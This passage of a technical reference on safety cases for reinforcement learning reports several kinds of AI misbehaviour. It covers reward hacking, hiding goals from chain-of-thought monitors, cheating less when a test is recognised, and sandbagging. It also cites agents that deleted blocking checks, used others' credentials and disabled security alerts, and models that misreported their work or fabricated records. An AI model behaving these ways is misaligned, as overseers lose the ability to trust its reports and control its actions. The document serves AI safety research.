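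Astral Codex Ten describes the environments as automatically graded, so most of the rewards were probably not learned. The spread should depend mainly on which behaviour the training reinforced, and a learned reward can reinforce cheating too. The experiment doesn't show whether cheating reinforced by a learned reward would spread as far.

The forum post *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* quotes researchers who ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's November 2025 study on a model from a different training run and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. They also report that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout, so the model had little bad behaviour to generalise from. This null result is evidence that training can go well when hacking is rare, but it is not evidence that frequent hacking is harmless.

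A developer can therefore resolve the defeater in two ways. The first is to measure how often the policy hacked successfully during the run and show that it almost never did. This requires detecting hacks, which was also the problem with the judges. The second is to compare the policy with the reference policy on tasks far from the training ones, both with and without signs of grading. If harmful replies became more common only when there were signs of grading, the developer has found the Hacker Opus pattern and could return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began.

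### Training that spreads good behaviour

Good behaviour can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, humility about what one knows, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A conversation might, for example, encourage a model to overstate a scientific conclusion. The researchers added a small amount of this material to an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning run. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, using the same amount of computation, but without the added material.

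The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The benchmarks included tests of deception, honesty, reward hacking and harmful behaviour by agents, and their tasks and grading differed from those in training. The team then restricted the material to conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. When they removed all the health and science conversations instead, it still improved on health tests that used criteria written by physicians.

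The gains also persisted when the team tried to undo them. Prompts telling the model to adopt a harmful persona damaged its health answers less than the comparison model's, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. In a further test, the team fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The model with the beneficial training deteriorated somewhat less on health questions and much less elsewhere. But the other model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that separating the two effects needs more work.

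The result makes it more plausible that a developer can steer the spread in a good direction. It does not discharge the defeater, because counting 44 of 53 benchmarks as improved gives equal weight to tiny and large improvements, and many of the benchmarks measure related things. The experiment also leaves open whether a small amount of beneficial material could offset a strong incentive to cheat, like the one in the environments that produced Hacker Opus. The reward for traits like humility is presumably learned, so a developer who adds the material would also have to defend that reward model.

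### When graders read the reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is useful evidence for C5 because it may include a plan to skip a check, which a monitor can detect even if the final answer doesn't reveal it. The evidence is good only if training has not rewarded the policy for how its reasoning reads. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a skipped check, the policy can raise its reward either by doing the check or by skipping it without mentioning it.

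How much the policy changes depends on the size of the penalty and the amount of optimisation. Suppose a grader takes off 0.2 points when the assistant's reasoning admits a skipped check. At β = 0.1, the exact solution to the training problem cuts the odds of the admission, relative to the same behaviour without it, to $e^{-0.2/0.1}$, or about 14% of what they were. Now suppose the grader sees the reasoning in only 1.5% of training episodes, and the policy can't tell which ones. The average penalty is then 0.003 points, which leaves the odds at $e^{-0.003/0.1}$, or about 97% of what they were. But at β = 0.001 the same average penalty cuts them to 5%, so a small leak of reasoning to the grader that is harmless in one run can be serious in another.

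OpenAI dealt with such a leak in 2026. It built a system to detect training on chains of thought, scanned its earlier runs, and found that some of the AI graders used to train several recent models had seen the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of attempts at a task). OpenAI investigated and concluded that the leak was unlikely to have had substantial effects on *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. It sent an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

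Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

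The disclosure and the review together make up a real claim and a real challenge to it. Neither organisation used this reference's labels, but the exchange fits them well:

```
Claim: Grading some of the reasoning did not substantially reduce what a
    monitor can learn from it.
    Strong effect on graders (rebutting): Unless seeing the reasoning
        changed the graders' scores a great deal.  [Discharged]
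        Evidence: Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that
            did not about as often as two graders that did not see it,
            with slightly different prompts, agreed with each other.
    General loss (rebutting): Unless the reasoning became much less useful
        to monitors overall.  [Discharged]
        Evidence: The monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the
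            affected stages of training.
    Rare omission (rebutting): Unless the policy stopped mentioning
        something rare but important.  [Residual]
    Weak effect, long training (undercutting): Unless an effect too small
        to measure still adds up over the whole run.  [Residual]
```

OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood found no major fault with the score and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused.

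The remaining 20% comes largely from a scenario that neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect. Suppose the policy's reasoning refers to a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 15 in every million trajectories in the run. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, which would leave the monitorability score unchanged. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the leak had suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

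The comparison between graders can't exclude the scenario either. If two graders with slightly different prompts disagree 3% of the time, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. Then 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

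To address the doubt about scale, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning in experiments and looked for changes. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found this compelling for the properties measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare mentions of a bad goal might change at a different speed during training, so Redwood asked for similar experiments on such properties.

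How far an outsider should accept the claim therefore depends partly on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood's reviewer found the case very reasonable if the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, but not at all convincing if OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication. A reviewer inside the company who could see the transcripts and how much training was done might be able to resolve both remaining doubts.

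If the scenario were true, it would weaken one half of C5 more than the other. Redwood expects that the policy would still have to think through a harmful action, so its reasoning would reveal most attempts and the monitor would still give a timely warning. But the developer would lose the occasional remark that shows the policy has a bad goal, which is evidence about whether training went well.

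Keeping the reasoning away from graders is necessary, and an automatic check on every run is a sensible way to do it. Redwood warns that keeping them separate may not be enough. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, and the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding only the final answers can also change the reasoning that precedes them. Either effect could be larger than the effect of a small leak of reasoning to the graders. To discharge the defeater, a developer would need to measure monitorability directly, before and after training, and test for rare and specific admissions as well as average monitorability.

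Results from more recent models suggest that developers cannot treat such measurements as a formality. OpenAI reports in its system card (a safety document published with a model) that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the new model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

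### When the policy recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or oversees a task, whether in training, evaluation or real use. OpenAI found that this reasoning became more common during parts of the reinforcement learning of o3 and later models. The training aimed at general capabilities, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. This makes sense, because a policy that correctly guesses what a grader wants will earn more reward. The same guesswork then affects the developer's later tests.

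*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although the obvious worry is that models behave better under test. The test measured whether an agent heeds warnings that it comes across while working on a long task. All six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in comparable decisions in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The real decisions came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

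The models often recognised the test. Their reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But recognising the test mattered less than which purpose they inferred for it. Many took it for a test of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. An agent should ignore such instructions, so a model that mistakes a genuine warning for one will ignore the warning too. When models guessed this wrong purpose, they heeded the warning in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 61.3% when they guessed the right one and 46.1% overall.

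Those percentages alone can't establish a cause, since a more careful model might be better both at guessing the purpose and at heeding warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what the models were told. Telling them that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge.

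Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, shows the more familiar pattern of cheating less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment built to tempt AI agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

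The two results may be more compatible than they seem. The line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned a test and said that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose. On this reading, a model does better when it knows the purpose and worse when it guesses wrongly, so a developer who knows only that the policy recognised a test can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

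Fable 5.2 also shows how good results can mislead. It cheated about 10% of the time across the researcher's full set of such environments, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. Yet it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The researcher at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged some cases as cheating, because the model's account of its work was so plausible, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

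A larger sample will not correct this kind of error and will only make the developer more confident in the wrong rate. Suppose the cleaning assistant gives dangerous advice in 3 of every 10,000 replies when it believes the user is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, the developer will measure 0.6 dangerous replies in 10,000, which is within C0's limit of 1. The rate in real conversations will be 2.7, which exceeds the limit.

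These numbers are invented, but independent testers have already declined to rely on such results. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its thinking, so it may recognise evaluations even more often than its mentions suggest. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about alignment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

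GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, as quoted in thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, although the newer one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He also suspects the model of underperforming on tests of biological knowledge, where OpenAI's own results showed little progress but one outside evaluator found large improvements. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, which alone could explain much of the disagreement. The similar alignment scores could mean that the newer model is as well behaved as the older one, or that it has become better at recognising what the tests are about.

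### Evidence from real use

The most natural remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. In December 2026, OpenAI described its attempts to do this in an account of how it measures alignment. It takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, based on the original records. OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*, and it removes many of the cues that a test is artificial.

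There is some evidence that this method works. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used it to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For categories of behaviour whose rates had changed by more than half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on prompts written to be challenging were correct in 7 of 13, about what chance would produce. To support C0, however, a developer needs the rate itself, not just the direction of change. OpenAI also warns that the imitated tools sometimes give inconsistent responses, which a capable model can notice. Later models may therefore recognise a simulation that earlier models took for real.

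Monitoring the model in real use avoids this problem, but the evidence comes late, monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use of its models. It found one case in which a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts and switched them off. Staff at an AI company don't use a model as the public does, so this monitoring provides little evidence of how common such problems would be elsewhere.

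OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. An audit can refute the claim that a model never does something, but it can't provide a rate for C0, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures and ordinary users mostly don't.

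The second half of C5 also needs evidence collected during the run. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across the steps of its reinforcement learning, and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. C0's final clause requires this kind of monitoring. However, the doubts about graded reasoning also apply to a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning, and the policy may recognise that it is in training.

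Hsu and Arnesen's comparison suggests how to use a test that has become recognisable. Models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though every score was too low. The developer of the cleaning assistant could therefore use an artificial test to choose between two versions of the policy. But to show that the chosen version stays below 1 harmful reply in 10,000, the developer would have to measure how far that version's test results differ from its behaviour in real use, and repeat the measurement for each new version.

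## Finding defeaters, settling them and stating the remaining doubt

The developer of the cleaning assistant already has to answer doubts about distribution shift, the judges, the optimiser and the evidence. Those doubts apply to almost any learned reward. The developer must also look for doubts specific to this run, decide when each one is settled, and tell whoever approves the run how much doubt is left.

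### Why someone else should raise the objections

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) warn that an author who concentrates on proving a claim risks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They give the Nimrod crash as an example. A developer with this bias might unintentionally test the reward model on the prompts it handles best.

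*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, accepts that developers will be biased and proposes countering their bias with an opposing one. The developer argues for the system as strongly as possible, while separate challengers look for flaws. The developer's team first attacks its own argument, using checklists and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the case has failed and ask why. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation then challenge it, followed by outsiders. The developer revises the case after each stage.

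Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a single round of objections to that case, which took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy.

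DeepMind assumed that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as starting at $1 billion, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that.

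The review shows that outsiders with little access can find serious problems. It had no comparison group, and Bloomfield is one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, so the review doesn't show that this method finds more problems than another would.

Challengers can also build a *counter-case*, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents counterclaims and counter-cases as Assurance 2.0's method for reducing confirmation bias. For the cleaning assistant, a challenger would start from the claim that training makes more than 1 reply in 10,000 dangerous, then look for the best evidence for it. That search would quickly lead to the replies the reward model scores highest, which someone defending C0 has less reason to read.

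### A checklist of places to look

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories, with examples from small drones. The right-hand column below is this reference's own attempt to apply the categories to the cleaning assistant.

| Category | Drone example | Cleaning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights "show" that the battery will last eight minutes | Accuracy on old replies "shows" accuracy on new ones |
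| Context | The wind is stronger than anticipated | Users ask about medicines |
| Evidence validity | A wind model's training data left out tall buildings | The same raters labelled the training and test data |
| Requirements | The published radio range doesn't say whether it allows for trees | "Injure" doesn't say whether it includes a mild rash |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter | The monitor learned from the same comparisons as the reward model |
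| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio | Somebody submits false preference labels |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector | The assistant finds a kind of harm that nobody has thought of |

The taxonomy is based on a small sample of six safety arguments from ten papers, some of them by the researchers themselves. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a fixed list may discourage people from looking beyond it. The taxonomy also has no category for a policy that drifts towards a learned reward model's mistakes during training. Training changes a policy in whatever direction raises its measured score, whereas wind doesn't change in response to a drone's wind gauge. The closest categories are data drift, which the taxonomy lists under evidence validity, and adversarial action, which covers only malicious intent. A developer who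 used only this checklist could easily miss the stronger-search defeater.

Many of the drone examples are also closer to ways the drone could fail than to flaws in an argument. A safety engineer would find "the battery becomes detached in flight" through ordinary hazard analysis. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that Patrick Graydon made a similar point in 2025, and that his remarks suggest a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The developer of the cleaning assistant needs a list of dangerous chemical mixtures as well as a list of weak inferences.

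### What language models find and what they miss

Language models can produce objections with very little effort. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and two co-authors gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one at a time, and asked for every defeater it could find. One case, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by people. The other, for a drone battery, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The model received no other information about either system.

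It fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had identified in each case and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. On the drone case, it also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had overlooked, including the drone repeatedly dodging outside interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. But some of its suggestions were far-fetched, such as budget constraints.

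The 17 misses are the most relevant result for a learned reward, because the model tended to miss defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim at CERN was that a safety system would react to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it. The model missed this defeater, which challenged the assumption that the system was monitoring the right signal. An assurance case for a learned reward can contain the same sort of assumption, such as that the labellers prefer harmless replies.

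In another early study, Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the rules of eliminative argumentation. Two experts marked its answers to 22 questions from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model did best on how the elements connect (1.13) and worst on what they mean (1.78). Some questions asked for sample defeaters, but none required the model to find the weak points of a real case.

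Both models are now several generations old, so a current one would probably do better. Judging whether its objections are good is harder. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed about 170 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers had scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance. On why the cruise-control flaws mattered, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as if each reviewer had assigned the same mix of scores at random.

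Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring instead and report an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.84. When two reviewers disagreed, they seem to have counted a prediction as correct if it matched either one. Measured against one reviewer at a time, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. A developer can therefore use language models to add to the list of doubts, but should not let a model decide which doubts to drop. None of these studies used an argument about a learned reward.

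### Recording a doubt so that someone else can check it

A single line in a diagram rarely contains enough information to settle a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) notes that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The researchers reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and turned them into a one-page card with headings for what, why, who, when, where and how. The card below uses their fields to describe a distribution shift defeater, with invented details.

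```
DEFEATER CARD
ID: CL-07   Tag: distribution shift   Type: evidence validity
Version: 1.0   Date: 12 May   Status: open

WHAT
  Affected nodes: C3, and through it C0
  Description: Unless the reward model overrates replies that the policy
      has learned to write since the last accuracy test.
  Source: Experts read the 200 highest-scoring replies at step 1,500.
      Three recommended bleach with glass cleaner.
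WHY
  Rationale: The accuracy test used replies from the March policy. None
      of them mentioned glass cleaner.
  Underlying assumption: The experts' judgement of the three is right.
  Severity and impact: High. The advice could injure a user, and training
      makes high-scoring replies more common.
WHO
  Automated: none
  Human: two chemists and a machine-learning engineer, none of whom
      worked on the reward model
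WHEN
  Trigger: The policy finds wording that the comparisons did not include.
  Frequency: 3 of the top 200 replies. Rate among all replies unknown.
  Phase: training
WHERE
  Component: reward model 4
  Operational context: questions about stains and limescale
HOW
  Monitoring and mitigation: Return to the checkpoint at step 1,000,
      label fresh replies, retrain the reward model and resume. Repeat
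      the expert review every 250 steps.
  Reliability and validity: not yet tested
  Limitations: The review covers only high-scoring replies.
  Residual risks: dangerous wording too rare to appear in a review
COMMENTS
  Retraining produces reward model 5, so C0 and the evidence for C2 will
  need updating.
```

The frequency field is hard to fill in, and trying to do so shows the developer which figure is missing. C0 limits the rate of bad replies among all replies, and finding three among the 200 with the highest scores doesn't establish that rate. A developer who had only written "possible distribution shift" might not have noticed the gap. The expertise field similarly lets a later auditor see that chemists read the replies and that nobody with medical training did.

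Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone and on a program built out of DNA, and published twelve more, but have not yet tested whether other people find them useful. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies awkward doubts to make the case look stronger. A neat set of cards can make such a misleading case more convincing.

### When an answer settles a doubt

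In the example, the experts' review has *sustained* the doubt about reward model 4, because the model does overrate replies that the policy has learned to write. The developer has to change the system, so it labels new replies and trains reward model 5. The new model gives all three glass-cleaner replies a low score.

The developer has now responded to the objection but hasn't resolved it. The three replies were only examples, and the doubt is about what the policy will learn to write next. Almost any reward model would score those three replies low after training on them, so the result would be much the same even if the model had a similar flaw elsewhere. Suppose the probability of that result is $p = 0.99$ for a sound reward model and $q = 0.95$ for a flawed one. Assurance 2.0's measure of evidential weight, $(p-q)/(p+q)$, is then only 0.02.

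To resolve the doubt, the developer has to train the policy against version 5 and have experts check the trained policy's replies. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 contains no harmful replies only 5% of the time. If 1 in a million is harmful, this happens 97% of the time. Finding no harmful replies in the sample therefore favours the lower rate over the higher one with a weight of 0.90.

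The drone card in *Defeater Cards* also proposes a remedy that leaves part of the doubt unanswered. The doubt is that the drone's sensors can disagree when something partly blocks their view or when there is clutter on the radar. The remedy stops the camera from pointing near the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. The card rightly leaves the defeater open and lists the failure of several sensors at once as a residual risk.

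Someone can still challenge that answer, for instance by pointing out that the experts read replies to training prompts, but real users phrase their questions differently. Such challenges could continue forever, so Assurance 2.0 requires only that no *credible* doubt remain that could change the conclusion. A challenger therefore has to give a reason for a doubt, and a developer who dismisses a doubt has to record why.

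Barrett and colleagues call a defeater "exploratory" if it is a doubt about the claim and "exact" if it is an assertion that the claim is false. If an exploratory defeater turns out to be right, the claim is unsupported, whereas if an exact one is right, the claim is false. A doubt that nobody resolves also leaves the claim unsupported.

The developer can avoid this by accepting the doubt as residual, but only after assessing how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. DeepMind listed several defeaters in its safety case and said that the case would still hold in the near future. The external reviewers objected that the case neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. For the cleaning assistant, "some dangerous wording may be too rare to find" would be an inadequate entry. A reviewer could dispute a more specific entry, such as "At a million replies a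 day, wording as rare as one in a million would reach about one user a day, and the head of product safety accepts this because a filter blocks known mixtures."

### Deciding which doubt to tackle first

Every defeater has to be settled eventually, but the order affects how much work the developer wastes. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with doubts about the reasoning itself, then taking those that would force large changes to the system or the argument. Distribution shift and stronger search both attack inferences, so for a learned reward they belong at the front. The developer ranks the rest by a score:

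$$\text{priority} = \frac{w_P\,P + w_I\,I}{w_E\,E}$$

Here $P$ is the estimated probability that the doubt is correct, $I$ is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if someone refuted the doubt, $E$ is the relative effort of investigating it, and the three $w$'s are weights the team chooses in advance.

Their worked example comes from an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. All the inputs are hypothetical, and all weights are set to 1. One defeater is that new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. It has $P = 0.75$, $I = 0.08$ and $E = 0.6$, which gives a priority of 1.38. The other defeater is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. It has $P = 0.65$, $I = 0.03$ and $E = 0.8$, which gives a priority of 0.85, so the team would investigate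 the unnoticed attacks first.

In the example, the values of $I$ are about a tenth of the values of $P$, so with equal weights the impact hardly affects the score. The researchers advise teams to check how far their choice of weights changes the ranking. The score also has no term for how badly anyone could be hurt. A developer would need to add one, or a likely doubt about mild rashes could rank above an unlikely one about toxic gas.

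It is also unclear where $P$ should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried asking 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate it over several rounds, with a summary of each round passed to the next. Repeated runs gave similar answers for eight defeaters to the cyberattack argument, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that the estimates are right.

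### What the confidence figures mean

Once the developer has settled most of the doubts, an executive will want to know how confident to be. In eliminative argumentation, confidence is the number of defeaters removed out of the number listed, so a case with 18 of 20 removed is written 18|20.

The count of 18|20 is useful as a record of progress through a particular list of doubts, but it is not a 90% probability. It gives a typing error in the test script the same weight as distribution shift, and the two doubts still open could be the ones that matter. A developer could add 20 trivial doubts, remove them all and reach 38|40 without making anything safer. If an honest challenger finds a serious new doubt, the count drops to 18|21, even though everyone now understands the system better.

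Assurance 2.0 also has ways to calculate a probability. Barrett and colleagues applied two of them to the seven-day claim, which rests on seven parts: three pieces of evidence, a side claim for each, and a side claim that the three together are enough. All seven must hold. If they are independent, the probability that they all hold is the *product* of the separate probabilities. The *sum of doubts* instead adds up the probability that each part is false and subtracts the total from 1. With the same confidence $p$ in every part, a target of 95% requires

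$$p^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.9927$$

$$1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - \frac{0.05}{7} \approx 0.9929$$

Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part.

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

The more ordinary confidence figures in the example run from 60% to 90%. Multiplying them gives 17%. The corresponding doubts add up to more than 1, so the method that sums doubts gives zero confidence. The same arithmetic applies to C0, which rests on five claims and a side claim. To be 95% confident in C0, the developer would need about 99.2% confidence in each of the six, and nothing in the research on learned rewards supports a figure that high for C3.

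The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole claim. This limit holds even when the parts are related, because the chance that at least one of them is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product method depends on it. The parts of C0 are related. If the experts who vouch for the labels also check the trained policy, one gap in their knowledge undermines both C1 and C3.

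More fundamentally, both methods give more thorough arguments lower scores. An author who covers a difficult inference in one step and rates it 99% gets 99%, while one who breaks the same inference into five steps rated 99% each gets 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by raising the result by hand, but that brings back the personal judgement the calculation was meant to constrain.

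In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway made a broader criticism after reviewing formulas of this kind. Supporters had mostly defended each formula with an example that gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the formulas could also give implausible ones. They concluded that nobody should rely on such numbers for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

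Defenders of Assurance 2.0 concede much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby check that an argument is sound before calculating anything, and recommend the probabilities mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for parts that involve predicting the future, but found that trying to estimate the figures improved the case. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence in DeepMind's case also found the exercise valuable, but found its outputs "not directly useful". So the arithmetic is worth doing to find weak parts and to see how much support a 95% claim needs, but an executive should not approve a training run on the basis of a calculated 95%.

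### What a clean test can establish

Testing gives a firmer number, although it answers a narrower question. The 30,000 or so clean replies needed for C0's limit of 1 in 10,000 are one case of a general rule. The highest harmful rate $r$ that a clean test of $n$ independent replies leaves plausible is the one at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

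A test of 3,000 replies with no failures supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This means that a policy failing at exactly that rate would show at least one failure in about 95% of such tests. The 95% is not the probability that C0 is true.

The rule's conditions are easy to break. One harmful reply raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so to tolerate one, the developer must plan in advance to sample about 47,000 replies. The rule also assumes that the judges recognise every harmful reply. If they catch only 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, a sample with no flagged replies supports a bound of only 6.8/n, and C0 requires about 68,000 replies. A developer who wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of cleaning question needs a full-size sample for each.

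Retesting until a sample comes out clean also makes the test unreliable. A policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so if the developer makes changes that don't help and retests after each one, the chance of at least one pass reaches 51% by the fourteenth test. The assurance case should record the failed tests along with the clean one.

Above all, the bound applies only to the policy and the kinds of prompt that the developer sampled. Thirty thousand clean replies from training step 1,000 don't establish the bound for the policy at step 2,000, and no sample is large enough to establish it if the policy recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

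### Doubts that nobody listed

An assurance case can fail because of a defeater missing from its list, even if the author has settled all the others. The author can add a side claim that nothing else could go wrong, but there is rarely good evidence for it.

Ecologists have a method for counting animals that might also help estimate how many defeaters are missing, though applying it here is this reference's own suggestion. Suppose two teams search the case separately, one finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. If both teams tend to notice the same things, the overlap is misleadingly large and the true number is higher. The teams should therefore differ as much as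 possible, and two copies of one language model would be a poor choice.

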